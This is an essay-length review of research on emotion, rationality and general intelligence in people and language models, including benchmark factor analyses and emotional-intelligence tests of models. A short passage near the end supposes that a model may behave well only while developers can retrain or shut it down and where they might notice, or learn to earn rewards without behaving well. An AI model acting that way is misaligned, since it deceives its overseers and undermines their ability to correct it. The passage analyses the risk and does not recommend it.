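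Another possible explanation for the patients' failure is that they couldn't give up a habit that used to pay. Decks A and B look very good at first. By Maia and McClelland's account, one of them pays $100 nine times before its first loss of $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. This is probably the most damaging result for the original interpretation, since the rearranged decks had the same uncertainty and the same average losses.

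In reply, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) said in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory had never depended on players being ignorant. According to the theory, emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not they are aware of the signals. On this view, the patients who could name the bad decks and still chose them are the best evidence for the theory. Abandoning a habit also needs a "stop" signal, which they think is emotional.

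The reply is right that knowledge is not enough, but the theory becomes hard to test if every failure to change course is attributed to a missing emotional signal. Maia and McClelland had also pointed out that brain damage might disconnect a person's knowledge from both her actions and her sweating. The missing sweat would then be another symptom of the damage, not the cause of the bad choices.

Neither side had measured detailed knowledge and sweating in the same players. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both in 32 people, mostly postgraduates. Most knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and before that point their sweating did not differ between when they were about to choose a good deck and when they were about to choose a bad one. Fernie and Tunney add that the difference in anticipatory sweating in the 1997 study was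 never statistically significant.

Some evidence still supports a role for processes outside awareness. In a study that Fernie and Tunney describe, detailed questions made people aware of the good decks earlier but did not change when they began to prefer them. People with amnesia can also learn to choose well if the game moves quickly enough, so a conscious memory of the payoffs may be unnecessary. In Fernie and Tunney's own data, players who came to understand the game were already sweating more after penalties from the bad decks before they understood it. Feeling a loss strongly may help people learn from it, or these players may have paid more attention.

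Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis call the evidence for the hypothesis "equivocal", which seems fair. The patients show that someone can have a normal IQ and manage life very badly, which is important whatever the cause. The evidence that a lack of bodily feelings causes this is much weaker. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotion can also harm decisions, and that patients with this damage do better than healthy people in some tasks.

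### Emotion as an interruption

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that emotion in people interrupts the current activity and puts a more urgent goal in its place. He reasoned that a mind with several needs, which can attend to only one thing at a time, needs a way to break off what it is doing when the world suddenly changes. Someone absorbed in a book, for example, has to notice smoke, stop reading and deal with the fire.

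Any agent with several goals and limited time has the same problem, but fear isn't the only solution. Computers already interrupt a running program when a battery is low or a sensor detects overheating. A mind also has to know when to stop deliberating, and Simon proposed accepting the first option that is good enough. With a rule like that, Damasio's patient would not have spent half an hour with his diary.

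The same goes for somatic markers, which label options as good or bad so that the mind need not examine them all. Chess programs do this by scoring each position and dropping lines of play that score badly. If these scores count as a kind of emotion, then the claim that decisions need emotion means only that they need some way to rank options, which nobody disputes. Damasio's theory doesn't require the body to react every time, since the brain can use a stored representation of the reaction instead. His patients are evidence about how human brains set priorities, and a differently built agent might set them by other means.

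### Stanovich on intelligence without rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that clever people can lack good judgement. He would keep the word "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure and use "rationality" for what they miss, rather than widen the meaning of "intelligence" as Gardner and Goleman did.

In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), Stanovich divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind works quickly and without effort, as when we recognise a face. The algorithmic mind does slow, deliberate work, such as long division, and can override the autonomous mind's answers. The reflective mind holds a person's goals and habits of thought, and determines whether the person tries to override a quick answer.

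Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. It actually costs 5 cents, since with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Nearly every adult can do this arithmetic, but many don't think to check. Stanovich distinguishes what people can do (the algorithmic mind) from what they tend to do (the reflective mind). People taking an IQ test are told to try their best on problems that obviously need thought, so the test measures the algorithmic mind well and the reflective mind poorly.

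People also need what he calls mindware, the rules and knowledge that good thinking uses. *Intelligence and Moral Development* gives the example of a test for an invented disease, hepatitis Z, which detects 99 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If only 2 people in 10,000 have the disease, the test will detect both of them but also give about 500 healthy people a positive result, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1 in 250 chance of being ill. (The review gives 1 in 500, which seems to count only one of the two sick people.) Most people think the patient is very likely to be ill. Someone who has never learned to ask how common a disease is will probably make this mistake, however bright she is.

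According to the same review, several cognitive scientists question the division of thinking into fast and slow because they doubt that speed is the important difference. Joshua Greene, for example, distinguishes choices based on a model of what an action will cause from choices based on how rewarding the action was in the past. Stanovich's complaint about IQ tests doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it requires only that people sometimes fail to use abilities they have.

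### Do rationality tests measure anything new?

If rationality is distinct from intelligence, a good test of it should correlate only moderately with IQ. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a test of rationality in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Its 20 parts cover topics including reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, resistance to misleading wording, overconfidence, financial knowledge, and belief in superstitions and conspiracies.

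Total scores correlated at about .70 with a short measure of cognitive ability, much higher than most correlations between intelligence and emotional skill or creativity. At .70, the more intelligent of two people is also the more rational about 75 per cent of the time. If both traits follow a bell curve, only about one in 40 people with an IQ of 130 would be below average in rationality.

Critics think that rationality tests largely measure g under another name. Nikki Blacksmith and colleagues compared general mental ability with a similar set of decision-making skills in a 2019 paper, whose title calls the two "theoretically distinct but empirically redundant". Many questions on rationality tests resemble IQ questions because they have right answers that a person can calculate. People are also more careful when they know they are being tested, which removes part of the difference between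 what they can do and what they usually do. A high correlation between rationality and IQ scores could therefore mean either that intelligent people are more rational or that the tests miss everyday carelessness.

One-sided reasoning is the clearest exception. Stanovich and West gave American students accident statistics about a dangerous car. Some read that the car was German and were asked whether America should ban it, while others read that it was American and were asked whether Germany should ban it. The students were more willing to ban the German car, although the danger was the same, and the more intelligent students were about as biased as the rest. In a 2013 review, Stanovich, West and Toplak reported that, across many kinds of experiment, the tendency to judge evidence in one's own favour has very little relation to intelligence.

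Most of these studies used university students, whose narrow range of ability lowers correlations but can't easily hide a strong relationship so completely. The finding also fits Stanovich's theory. A person can use a powerful algorithmic mind to examine both sides of a question or to build a better case for the side she already prefers, and an IQ test doesn't measure which she will do.

### A definition that includes whatever works

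Some AI researchers avoid the whole argument by defining intelligence through results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and found that most shared three elements: an agent, an environment that it doesn't fully know, and success at some goal. They summarised these as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the definition that Muehlhauser later borrowed, and then turned it into a formula:

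Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
| μ | One environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
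| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in every possible environment. The weight halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. This reflects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Number puzzles rely on the same principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but Legg and Hutter give another formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

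An environment can be almost anything that responds to what an agent does, including the Iowa Gambling Task, where the agent's actions are choosing decks and its rewards are the winnings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. E.V.R. would score badly there and in many environments that resemble ordinary life, whatever his IQ. So would someone who ignored how common a disease is when deciding on treatment. The definition therefore covers much of what Damasio and Stanovich say IQ tests miss.

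It covers emotional skill in the same way. For example, two agents might be equally good at continuing patterns, but when they also have to bargain with a buyer, only one can tell when the buyer is getting annoyed. The complexities and rewards in this table are invented.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward if the agent reads emotions | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern | 3 bits | 1/8 | .80 | .80 |
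| Bargaining | 5 bits | 1/32 | .90 | .40 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **.128** | **.113** |

The agent that reads emotions is more intelligent by this measure because the skill helps it get more reward. Legg and Hutter likewise count creativity and emotion in general only if they measurably affect performance. An agent that feels sympathy would get the same score as one that feels nothing but acts identically.

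But a realistic buyer would take far more than five bits to describe, and an environment that takes 1,000 more bits to describe has a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. Skill with people therefore counts in principle but adds almost nothing to the total. The same is true of chess, which is one reason Deep Blue would score very low. Legg and Hutter suggest that even people might not score especially high, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

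The score therefore depends heavily on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports connecting intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who cared about how agents perform among people could reasonably give social environments much more weight, which would make emotional skill matter more. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

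### Which goals are worth having

In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward. One environment might reward an agent for comforting a widow, and another for cheating her out of her savings. If the two are equally complex, success in either adds equally to the agent's intelligence.

The formula measures skill at reaching goals, the instrumental rationality that the orthogonality thesis is about. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe doesn't provide rewards, that people judge internally what is good or bad, and that a more accurate model would have a separate system for setting goals. But they don't ask whether some goals are better than others, and doing so would not change an agent's score.

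This limits how well the definition can be used to answer people who think that reason needs feeling. E.V.R. lost money and friends that he presumably wanted to keep, so he failed by his own standards, and a measure of success at goals can register that. It can't register a failure in a contented swindler who meets his own standards. He may read the widow's grief perfectly and use it to gain her trust, but he lacks concern for her. In most people, such concern is partly an emotion, and it affects both their goals and how well they achieve them.

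## Why these abilities go together in people, and whether the reasons hold for machines

People who reason well tend to be somewhat better at understanding emotions, have somewhat more original ideas and give to charity more often. These links are weak, and there are exceptions, such as intelligent people who swindle others without remorse. Whether the links would also hold in machines depends on why they hold in people.

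### A single capacity

The simplest explanation is that a single capacity, like Spearman's mental energy, underlies all these abilities. Later researchers looked for it in the speed of mental operations, the efficiency of nerve cells and the condition of white matter, the wiring between brain regions. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call white matter a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) write in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that after a century of research there is still no consensus about what g is.

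Brain damage also raises a difficulty for Spearman's idea of g as a mental energy that powers separate engines, because it can impair a person's spatial ability and spare their verbal ability, or the reverse. A defender of g can reply that the damage destroyed one engine and left the energy intact, but then it is hard to say where in the brain the energy is.

Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish a general factor that causes test scores from one that only summarises them. Several thermometers agree because the same temperature affects them all. An economic index rises when many companies do well, but it doesn't cause their results. Factor analysis can't determine whether g is a cause or a summary, because any table of entirely positive correlations mathematically yields a general factor. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore warn that g can give an "illusion of explanation".

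### Correlations from overlapping samples

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that tests can correlate without a general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), he argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with the presence or absence of such an ability.

Suppose each person rolls three dice once and keeps the results for life. The dice stand for unrelated mental processes. One test adds up dice 1 and 2, another adds up dice 2 and 3, and a third adds up dice 3 and 1. Any two tests share one of their two dice, so their totals correlate at .50. Factor analysis would find a general factor with a loading of .71 for every test, although no die counts towards all three.

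The same method reproduces the made-up table of four tests used earlier to illustrate factor analysis. This time each person has 100 dice, and each test score is the sum of a random selection of them.

| Tests | Dice in each | Shared dice, on average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape puzzles and vocabulary | 64 and 49 | 31.4 | .56 |
| Shape puzzles and arithmetic | 64 and 36 | 23.0 | .48 |
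| Shape puzzles and copying symbols | 64 and 25 | 16.0 | .40 |
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 49 and 36 | 17.6 | .42 |
| Vocabulary and copying symbols | 49 and 25 | 12.3 | .35 |
| Arithmetic and copying symbols | 36 and 25 | 9.0 | .30 |

These are exactly the correlations that a single factor produced before. A test's loading is now the square root of the share of dice it uses, so a test with a high loading is one that uses many processes. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise concludes that modern versions of the two theories are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

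Tredoux (2025) replies that Thomson never meant his model as a description of the mind, and that it restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. Tredoux has a point, because we could call the total of a person's 100 dice her general ability. But two people could get the same total from different dice, so the total would not be a single thing that a neuroscientist could find or an engineer could copy.

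Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, and that closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly with each other. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

### Bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. They think a few processes, the executive ones, are involved in far more tasks than the rest. These processes keep a goal in mind, update it and shut out distractions.

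In their theory, a person has to meet each kind of demand separately, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose someone can handle the verbal part of a word problem and the spatial part of a shape puzzle 90 per cent of the time. If she keeps track of the instructions only half the time, she will solve 45 per cent of both (.90 × .50). Her weak executive processes limit her scores on both tasks, which hides her verbal and spatial strengths.

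In experiments by John Duncan and colleagues, people read letters aloud from one side of a screen and were supposed to switch sides when a sign appeared telling them to do so. People more than one standard deviation below average in fluid intelligence almost always failed to follow the sign, while people above average hardly ever did. Those who failed could still repeat the instruction correctly afterwards, so they had understood it but had not kept it in mind during the task.

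If the theory is right, abilities should correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive processes, because the bottleneck causes more of their mistakes. The strength of g would then depend on who takes the tests.

### Skills that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest that mental abilities support each other as they develop, which they call mutualism. Better memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Similarly, if a study found that lakes with cleaner water also had more plants and more fish, a biologist could explain this without a general lake factor, because the parts of an ecosystem support each other.

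In their equations, each skill grows until it reaches this level:

final level = the skill's own limit + *M* × the sum of the other skills' final levels

*M* is how strongly one skill helps another. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. The limits averaged 3 and were uncorrelated, so a person with a high limit for one skill was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for another. When *M* was zero, the final skill levels were uncorrelated too. When *M* was .05, the skills reached about 12 on average (3 + .05 × 15 × 12), correlated at about .50 and fitted a single general factor.

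The skills correlate because an advantage in one raises the others. If a person's limit for one skill is 1 higher, that skill ends up about 1.14 higher and each of the other 15 about 0.19 higher.

Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that abstract thinking also helps people solve social and emotional problems, and that controlling their emotions well helps them succeed at school. When they made the links stronger within groups of skills than between groups, the simulation produced clusters under a general factor, much like the actual hierarchy of abilities. Weakening the links between groups further would produce something close to Gardner's separate intelligences.

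Gilles Gignac, a critic of the theory, argues that the general factor is already stable at age three, when skills have had little time to strengthen one another. The theory's supporters reject his premise. Van der Maas and colleagues now think that a general capacity, overlapping processes and skills strengthening one another could all contribute to the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests.

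### What to expect from a machine that learns from text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. The explanations for why these abilities go together in people lead to different expectations about such a system.

If one capacity underlies all abilities, whatever increases it in a machine should improve reasoning, emotional understanding and creativity together. Tuning a model on mathematics might make it a little more perceptive about people. But if the capacity in humans is the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, we can't infer from the human evidence what its counterpart in a machine would be.

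On Thomson's account, a machine's abilities should improve together to the extent that they share learned processes. Written questions about why someone feels relieved and about physics both require vocabulary, grammar and inference. Hearing tension in a voice relies much less on these, so a system trained only on text could be excellent at answering the question about relief but unable to detect the tension at all.

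Process overlap theory suggests that scores should correlate closely among weak models that lose track of their instructions, because this fault would lower their scores on every task. The correlations should be weaker among models that no longer have this fault. Machines could also have bottlenecks that people don't, such as a limit on how much text they can process at once.

If skills help one another develop, as mutualism holds, then the order of a model's training matters. Skills that a model learns together from varied text could help one another, but tuning comes late and is often narrow, so it could push one skill far ahead of the others. People's skills also help one another partly by changing their surroundings, as when a child who reads well chooses more books, but most models do not choose what they learn from.

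Krakauer points out that models' scores can also rise together for reasons that have little to do with how any model works. Later models tend to be better at everything, companies train on overlapping text, and developers work to improve scores on well-known tests. Positive correlations between test scores are therefore weaker evidence of a general capacity in models than in people of the same age.

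### From one species to other designs

Kovacs and Conway note that g describes differences between people, so the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no g. A correlation therefore depends on who is compared.

Colour vision in a puzzle with coloured triangles, for example, is like eyesight in a vocabulary test. It hardly affects the scores of people with normal sight, but it might explain much of the variation in a group whose colour vision is partly impaired.

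Decent conduct may depend on concern for others, which nearly everyone has to some degree. Because so few people lack it, studies of ordinary people could find that conduct varies with intelligence or schooling and still miss the role of concern. A machine might have no concern for others at all, and even a strong correlation among people cannot show how such a machine would behave.

Human correlations are still some evidence about machines that learn from what people produce. If people who reason carefully also describe feelings more accurately, a system that learns to continue their writing will encounter both qualities in the same texts. A system could also pick up from text the overlap that Hendel and Brysbaert found between emotional tests and vocabulary. An overlap that comes from healthy nerve cells or a stable childhood is much less likely to carry over to machines. The human evidence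 also becomes less relevant as training moves away from human writing, for instance when developers reward a model for solving problems by any method that works.

### Why moral conduct is a separate case

In people, the link between intelligence and good conduct probably depends on other things, including social emotions such as sympathy and guilt, which our ancestors evolved while living in groups. A machine that has read many descriptions of sympathy may understand it very well without having any.

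Upbringing could also create the link, because bright children may more quickly learn whatever their parents and teachers value. Training is the closest thing a machine has to an upbringing. A more capable model may learn good conduct faster if its developers teach it, but it may also learn faster how to earn rewards without behaving well.

People also rely deeply on cooperation, so it is unwise for them to disregard moral reasons, as Myers and Everett observe. An intelligent person is more likely to see this. A machine depends on developers who can retrain it or switch it off. This gives it a reason to behave well only while they have that power, and only where they might notice bad behavior.

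Myers and Everett accept that more capable language models currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety work, such as training on people's ratings and searching for failures before release. They say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation among released models exists mostly because companies choose to do this work, and it could disappear if competition led them to do less of it.

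### Do people expect a smarter machine to be more moral?

Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 British adults (the samples they list add up to 3,913) to test whether the public makes this distinction. The participants answered in 2023, according to Everett's *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, so they had not seen today's systems.

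In some studies, different groups read about a more or a less intelligent AI. In others, the same people rated a fictional AI called OmegaAI before and after reading about a breakthrough that made it far more intelligent. The five main studies also asked about a man called Tom, whose intelligence was high or low, or rose after he took a pill.

The table shows the effect of higher intelligence on ratings of the AI, in standard deviations. Where the same people answered twice or rated the change directly, the unit is the standard deviation of their changes, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

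| Study | People | What participants read about the AI | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 331 | Experts expect AI to surpass people, or never to match them | .48 | .40 | .70 |
| Pilot B | 374 | It finds a promising vaccine, or fails to | .63 | 1.13 | −.22 |
| Pilot C | 362 | A chatbot becomes superintelligent | .22 | −.16 | .80 |
| Pilot D | 332 | An autonomous agent becomes superintelligent | .38 | .37 | .68 |
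| 1a | 695 | Its intelligence is very high or very low | .76 | 1.16 | .00 |
| 1b | 739 | Its intelligence rises sharply | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| 2a | 353 | It is very good or very bad at reaching its goals | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| 2b | 362 | It becomes far better at reaching its goals | 1.07 (motivation) | 1.05 | −.17 |
| 3 | 365 | As in 2b, but people rate the change directly | .92 (motivation) | .78 | .46 |

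Studies 2a, 2b and 3 are the most informative because they separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgements, while motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers also told participants that "intelligence" meant only skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals were.

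Participants reasonably expected a more intelligent system to have more moral competence, but they also expected it to have more motivation. In Study 2a, intelligence accounted for 50 per cent of the variance in competence ratings and 16 per cent in motivation ratings, after the study's other factors were set aside. In Study 3, participants expected competence to rise by 1.25 standard deviations and motivation by 0.92.

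They made the same inference about Tom, but often less strongly. In Study 2b, perceived motivation rose by .56 for Tom, about half as much as for the AI, and trust in him hardly changed. The human evidence would justify the opposite, since there are more reasons for intelligence and decency to go together in people than in machines. Myers and Everett suggest that people think of morality as natural in humans but as something a machine has to compute.

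However, participants rated the highly intelligent AI as less moral than the average person. In Myers and Everett's supplementary results for Study 1a, it scored 3.49 out of 7 for morality, compared with 2.55 for the unintelligent AI.

Trust rose in every study except Pilot C, where it fell slightly. In Study 3, people who expected a larger increase in moral motivation also expected a larger increase in trustworthiness and less danger. After accounting for motivation, people who expected more competence had slightly less trust.

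The results for danger are inconsistent. Greater intelligence made machines seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies and less dangerous in two, but the decreases were so small that the researchers consider the evidence for them weak. They suggest that intelligence makes a machine seem more able to do harm but less likely to want to, and that these effects partly cancel out. The results for Tom are not much clearer. The article reports that higher intelligence made him seem less dangerous in Study 1a, but the supplementary table shows no significant change, and he seemed more dangerous in Studies 1b, 2b and 3.

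Asking people the same questions before and after a breakthrough may encourage them to change their answers, but that can't explain why ratings of morality were also higher when separate groups were compared. People may also tend to think well of anything impressive, though that would not easily explain why the effect was larger for competence than for motivation. Finally, participants may have assumed that responsible developers would make a powerful AI safe, although the descriptions of the breakthrough mentioned only intelligence.

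All the studies used short descriptions and ratings, so they do not show how people behave with a real system. Myers and Everett worry that people who believe intelligence makes machines safer will see less need for the safety work that currently makes that belief roughly true.

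## Emotional and creative ability in language models

Researchers can compare language models across benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), as Spearman compared boys across school subjects. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, researchers will find a general factor. A model's position on this factor is its capabilities score, the counterpart of a person's g score.

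### A general factor in models

The largest such comparison is by Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public website and removed near copies, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered common sense, reading, mathematics, and knowledge of fields such as law and health. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged .73, compared with about .45 to .50 for tests given to people. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people.

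Better measurement explains part of the difference. Models don't get tired, so a test can be thousands of questions long, and the median reliability of these tests was .97. Ilić and Gignac estimate that comparable human tests have a reliability of about .75 to .80 in practice. Correcting for measurement error raises the models' average correlation only from .73 to .75 but raises the human average to about .61, which removes nearly half of the difference.

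The models also varied enormously in size. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network) correlated .54 with the general factor, and scores rose most steeply among the smallest models. Testing such a group is a little like testing toddlers together with adults. The adults would do better on every test, so the correlations would be high even if abilities were barely related among adults. The tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoid calling their factor general intelligence, and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or something closer to acquired expertise.

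Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have changed. He divided models released from 2019 to 2025 into four periods and analysed their scores on general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models with complete results | Share of variance for the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
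| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the last period, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models gained a larger advantage on tasks that need a deep search for a solution, such as hard mathematics, than on tasks that need broad recall.

This may be right, but the 64 per cent is based on four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance. Random scores would give it about 60 per cent on average. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models to confirm a second factor. When he pooled the models cumulatively in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90 per cent.

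He also removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −.24. With five tests, the average must be about −.25 whatever the models are like, because a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. The negative average therefore doesn't support his view that models specialise beneath the general factor. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (.53) are more informative.

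Newer data do not show a collapse. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Twelve benchmarks, some of which imitated paid professional work, had complete results for 96 configurations, each a model run at one reasoning-effort setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was .79, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models, but the two studies are not independent because both used results from the same leaderboard operator.

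In Zhu's data, the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. In Krakauer's five benchmarks, the same kind of adjustment lowered the first component's share from 90 to 77 per cent. A general factor therefore remains among models of the same age, but neither adjustment can remove the effect of shared training data.

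Benchmark scores also show some structure besides the general factor. When Zhu predicted scores on each professional benchmark from the other 11, three factors worked slightly better than one, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. However, the professional benchmarks did not form their own factor. Other researchers have found three or even eight factors, and Zhu points out that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop looking for more.

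None of these studies tested models for emotional skill or original ideas. They show that models which are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding and factual questions, much as pupils who do well in French tend to do well in classics. Finding out whether such models are also perceptive or inventive requires separate evidence.

### Models on tests of emotional intelligence

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five written emotional intelligence tests that psychologists use with people. Each model took every test ten times. The researchers compared the models' results with those of the people in the tests' original trials.

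| Test | People | Average of six models | Weakest and strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion a situation would cause | 60% | 78% | 72–85% |
| Identifying a mixture of two emotions | 67% | 85% | 80–90% |
| Choosing what would most help someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% | 75–83% |
| Regulating one's own feelings at work | 56% | 86% | 78–92% |
| Managing other people's feelings at work | 45% | 75% | 67–85% |

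The models averaged 81 per cent and the people 56 per cent. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76 per cent. The researchers ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, and current models are several generations newer.

The models' lead was larger on the two workplace tests (30 points each) than on the first three tests (18 to 26 points). Memorising the answers would produce the opposite pattern, because the items of the first three tests are available online, while those of the workplace test on regulating feelings are under copyright. Questions that people found hard were also harder for the models, with a correlation of .46 across 105 items.

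The larger lead on the workplace tests may come from their instructions, which ask people what they would think or do, even though the scoring rewards the most effective strategy. A person may answer honestly that she would brood over her boss's criticism. A language model has no boss and no habit of brooding, so it probably treats the question as asking for the best response. If so, the tests measure the model's ability but partly measure people's tendencies.

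The size of the models' lead also depends on which people they are compared with. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave the first test in the table to 11 models and compared them with psychology students in Sydney, who scored 71 per cent rather than 60 per cent. GPT-4o still did better, at 80 per cent, but Gemini 1.5 Pro only matched the students. Three of the models also had perfect scores on stories about white lies, bluffs and misunderstandings, but the best human group in that comparison was British eight-year-olds.

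Results were much more uneven with pictures. Williams and Rosman showed three models photographs of eyes expressing six common emotions. GPT-4o recognised 83 per cent, the students in the comparison group 67 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 per cent, even though Claude had a perfect score on the stories and 73 per cent on the written emotional test. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised anger 81 per cent of the time and happiness 6 per cent. This fits Thomson's account, in which abilities correlate to the extent that they use the same processes. A model that learned mostly from text may use few of the same processes to read about relief and to see it in someone's eyes.

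The same study gave the models a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings. GPT-4o scored 14 and students scored about 45. Five of the models scored exactly zero, which suggests they did not answer properly. Questionnaires are weak evidence of emotional skill in people and weaker evidence in models, because a model's description of itself depends on how developers trained it to talk about feelings.

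Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, a paper funded by the AI company Inflection AI, that written tests with a single question and answer are too narrow. They say a test without voices or faces measures only skill with emotional language. They also want tests to follow a conversation over several turns, because a model may have to notice that it has upset someone and make amends. These are sensible requests. They add that a test should fail any unsafe response and reward kindness. That is reasonable for a company choosing a product, but it would mix ability with inclination, since a skilled manipulator also has to read feelings accurately.

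### Right answers and good conversation

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested both written answers and conversation. They gave nine models their benchmark, FACET, which has 480 items in Chinese and English.

They scored 300 of the items by accuracy, the percentage of answers that exactly matched the experts'. In one item, a woman finds that her husband has been deleting his messages to a former girlfriend, and she asks whether she should leave the two of them to chat. The model has to pick out her hidden anger or dissatisfaction from a list of 62 emotions. In other items, it has to choose a tactful response or rate the seriousness of a suicide risk from one to five.

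The remaining items have no single right answer. A user describes a problem, two models reply, and a judge who doesn't know which model wrote which reply picks the better one. Lv and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and it rises more for beating a stronger opponent. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11.

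| Model | Chinese accuracy | Chinese Elo | English accuracy | English Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 1088 | 57% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 825 | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 994 | 53% | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 975 | 47% | 1089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% | 1054 | 44% | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% | 1252 | 50% | 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 1214 | 47% | 1263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47% | 996 | 40% | 891 |
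| GLM-4.5 | 47% | 997 | 44% | 1150 |

GPT-5 ranked second for accuracy in both languages, but last for conversation in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 was below average for accuracy but ranked first or second for conversation. Across the nine models, accuracy and Elo rating correlate at about −.25 in Chinese and −.08 in English. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be statistically significant, so the true relationship could be moderate and either positive or negative, but these figures rule out one as close as that among the ordinary benchmarks.

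One example shows how GPT-5 fell short. A woman prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary, but her husband came home late without a present, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply identified that contrast as what must have hurt her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

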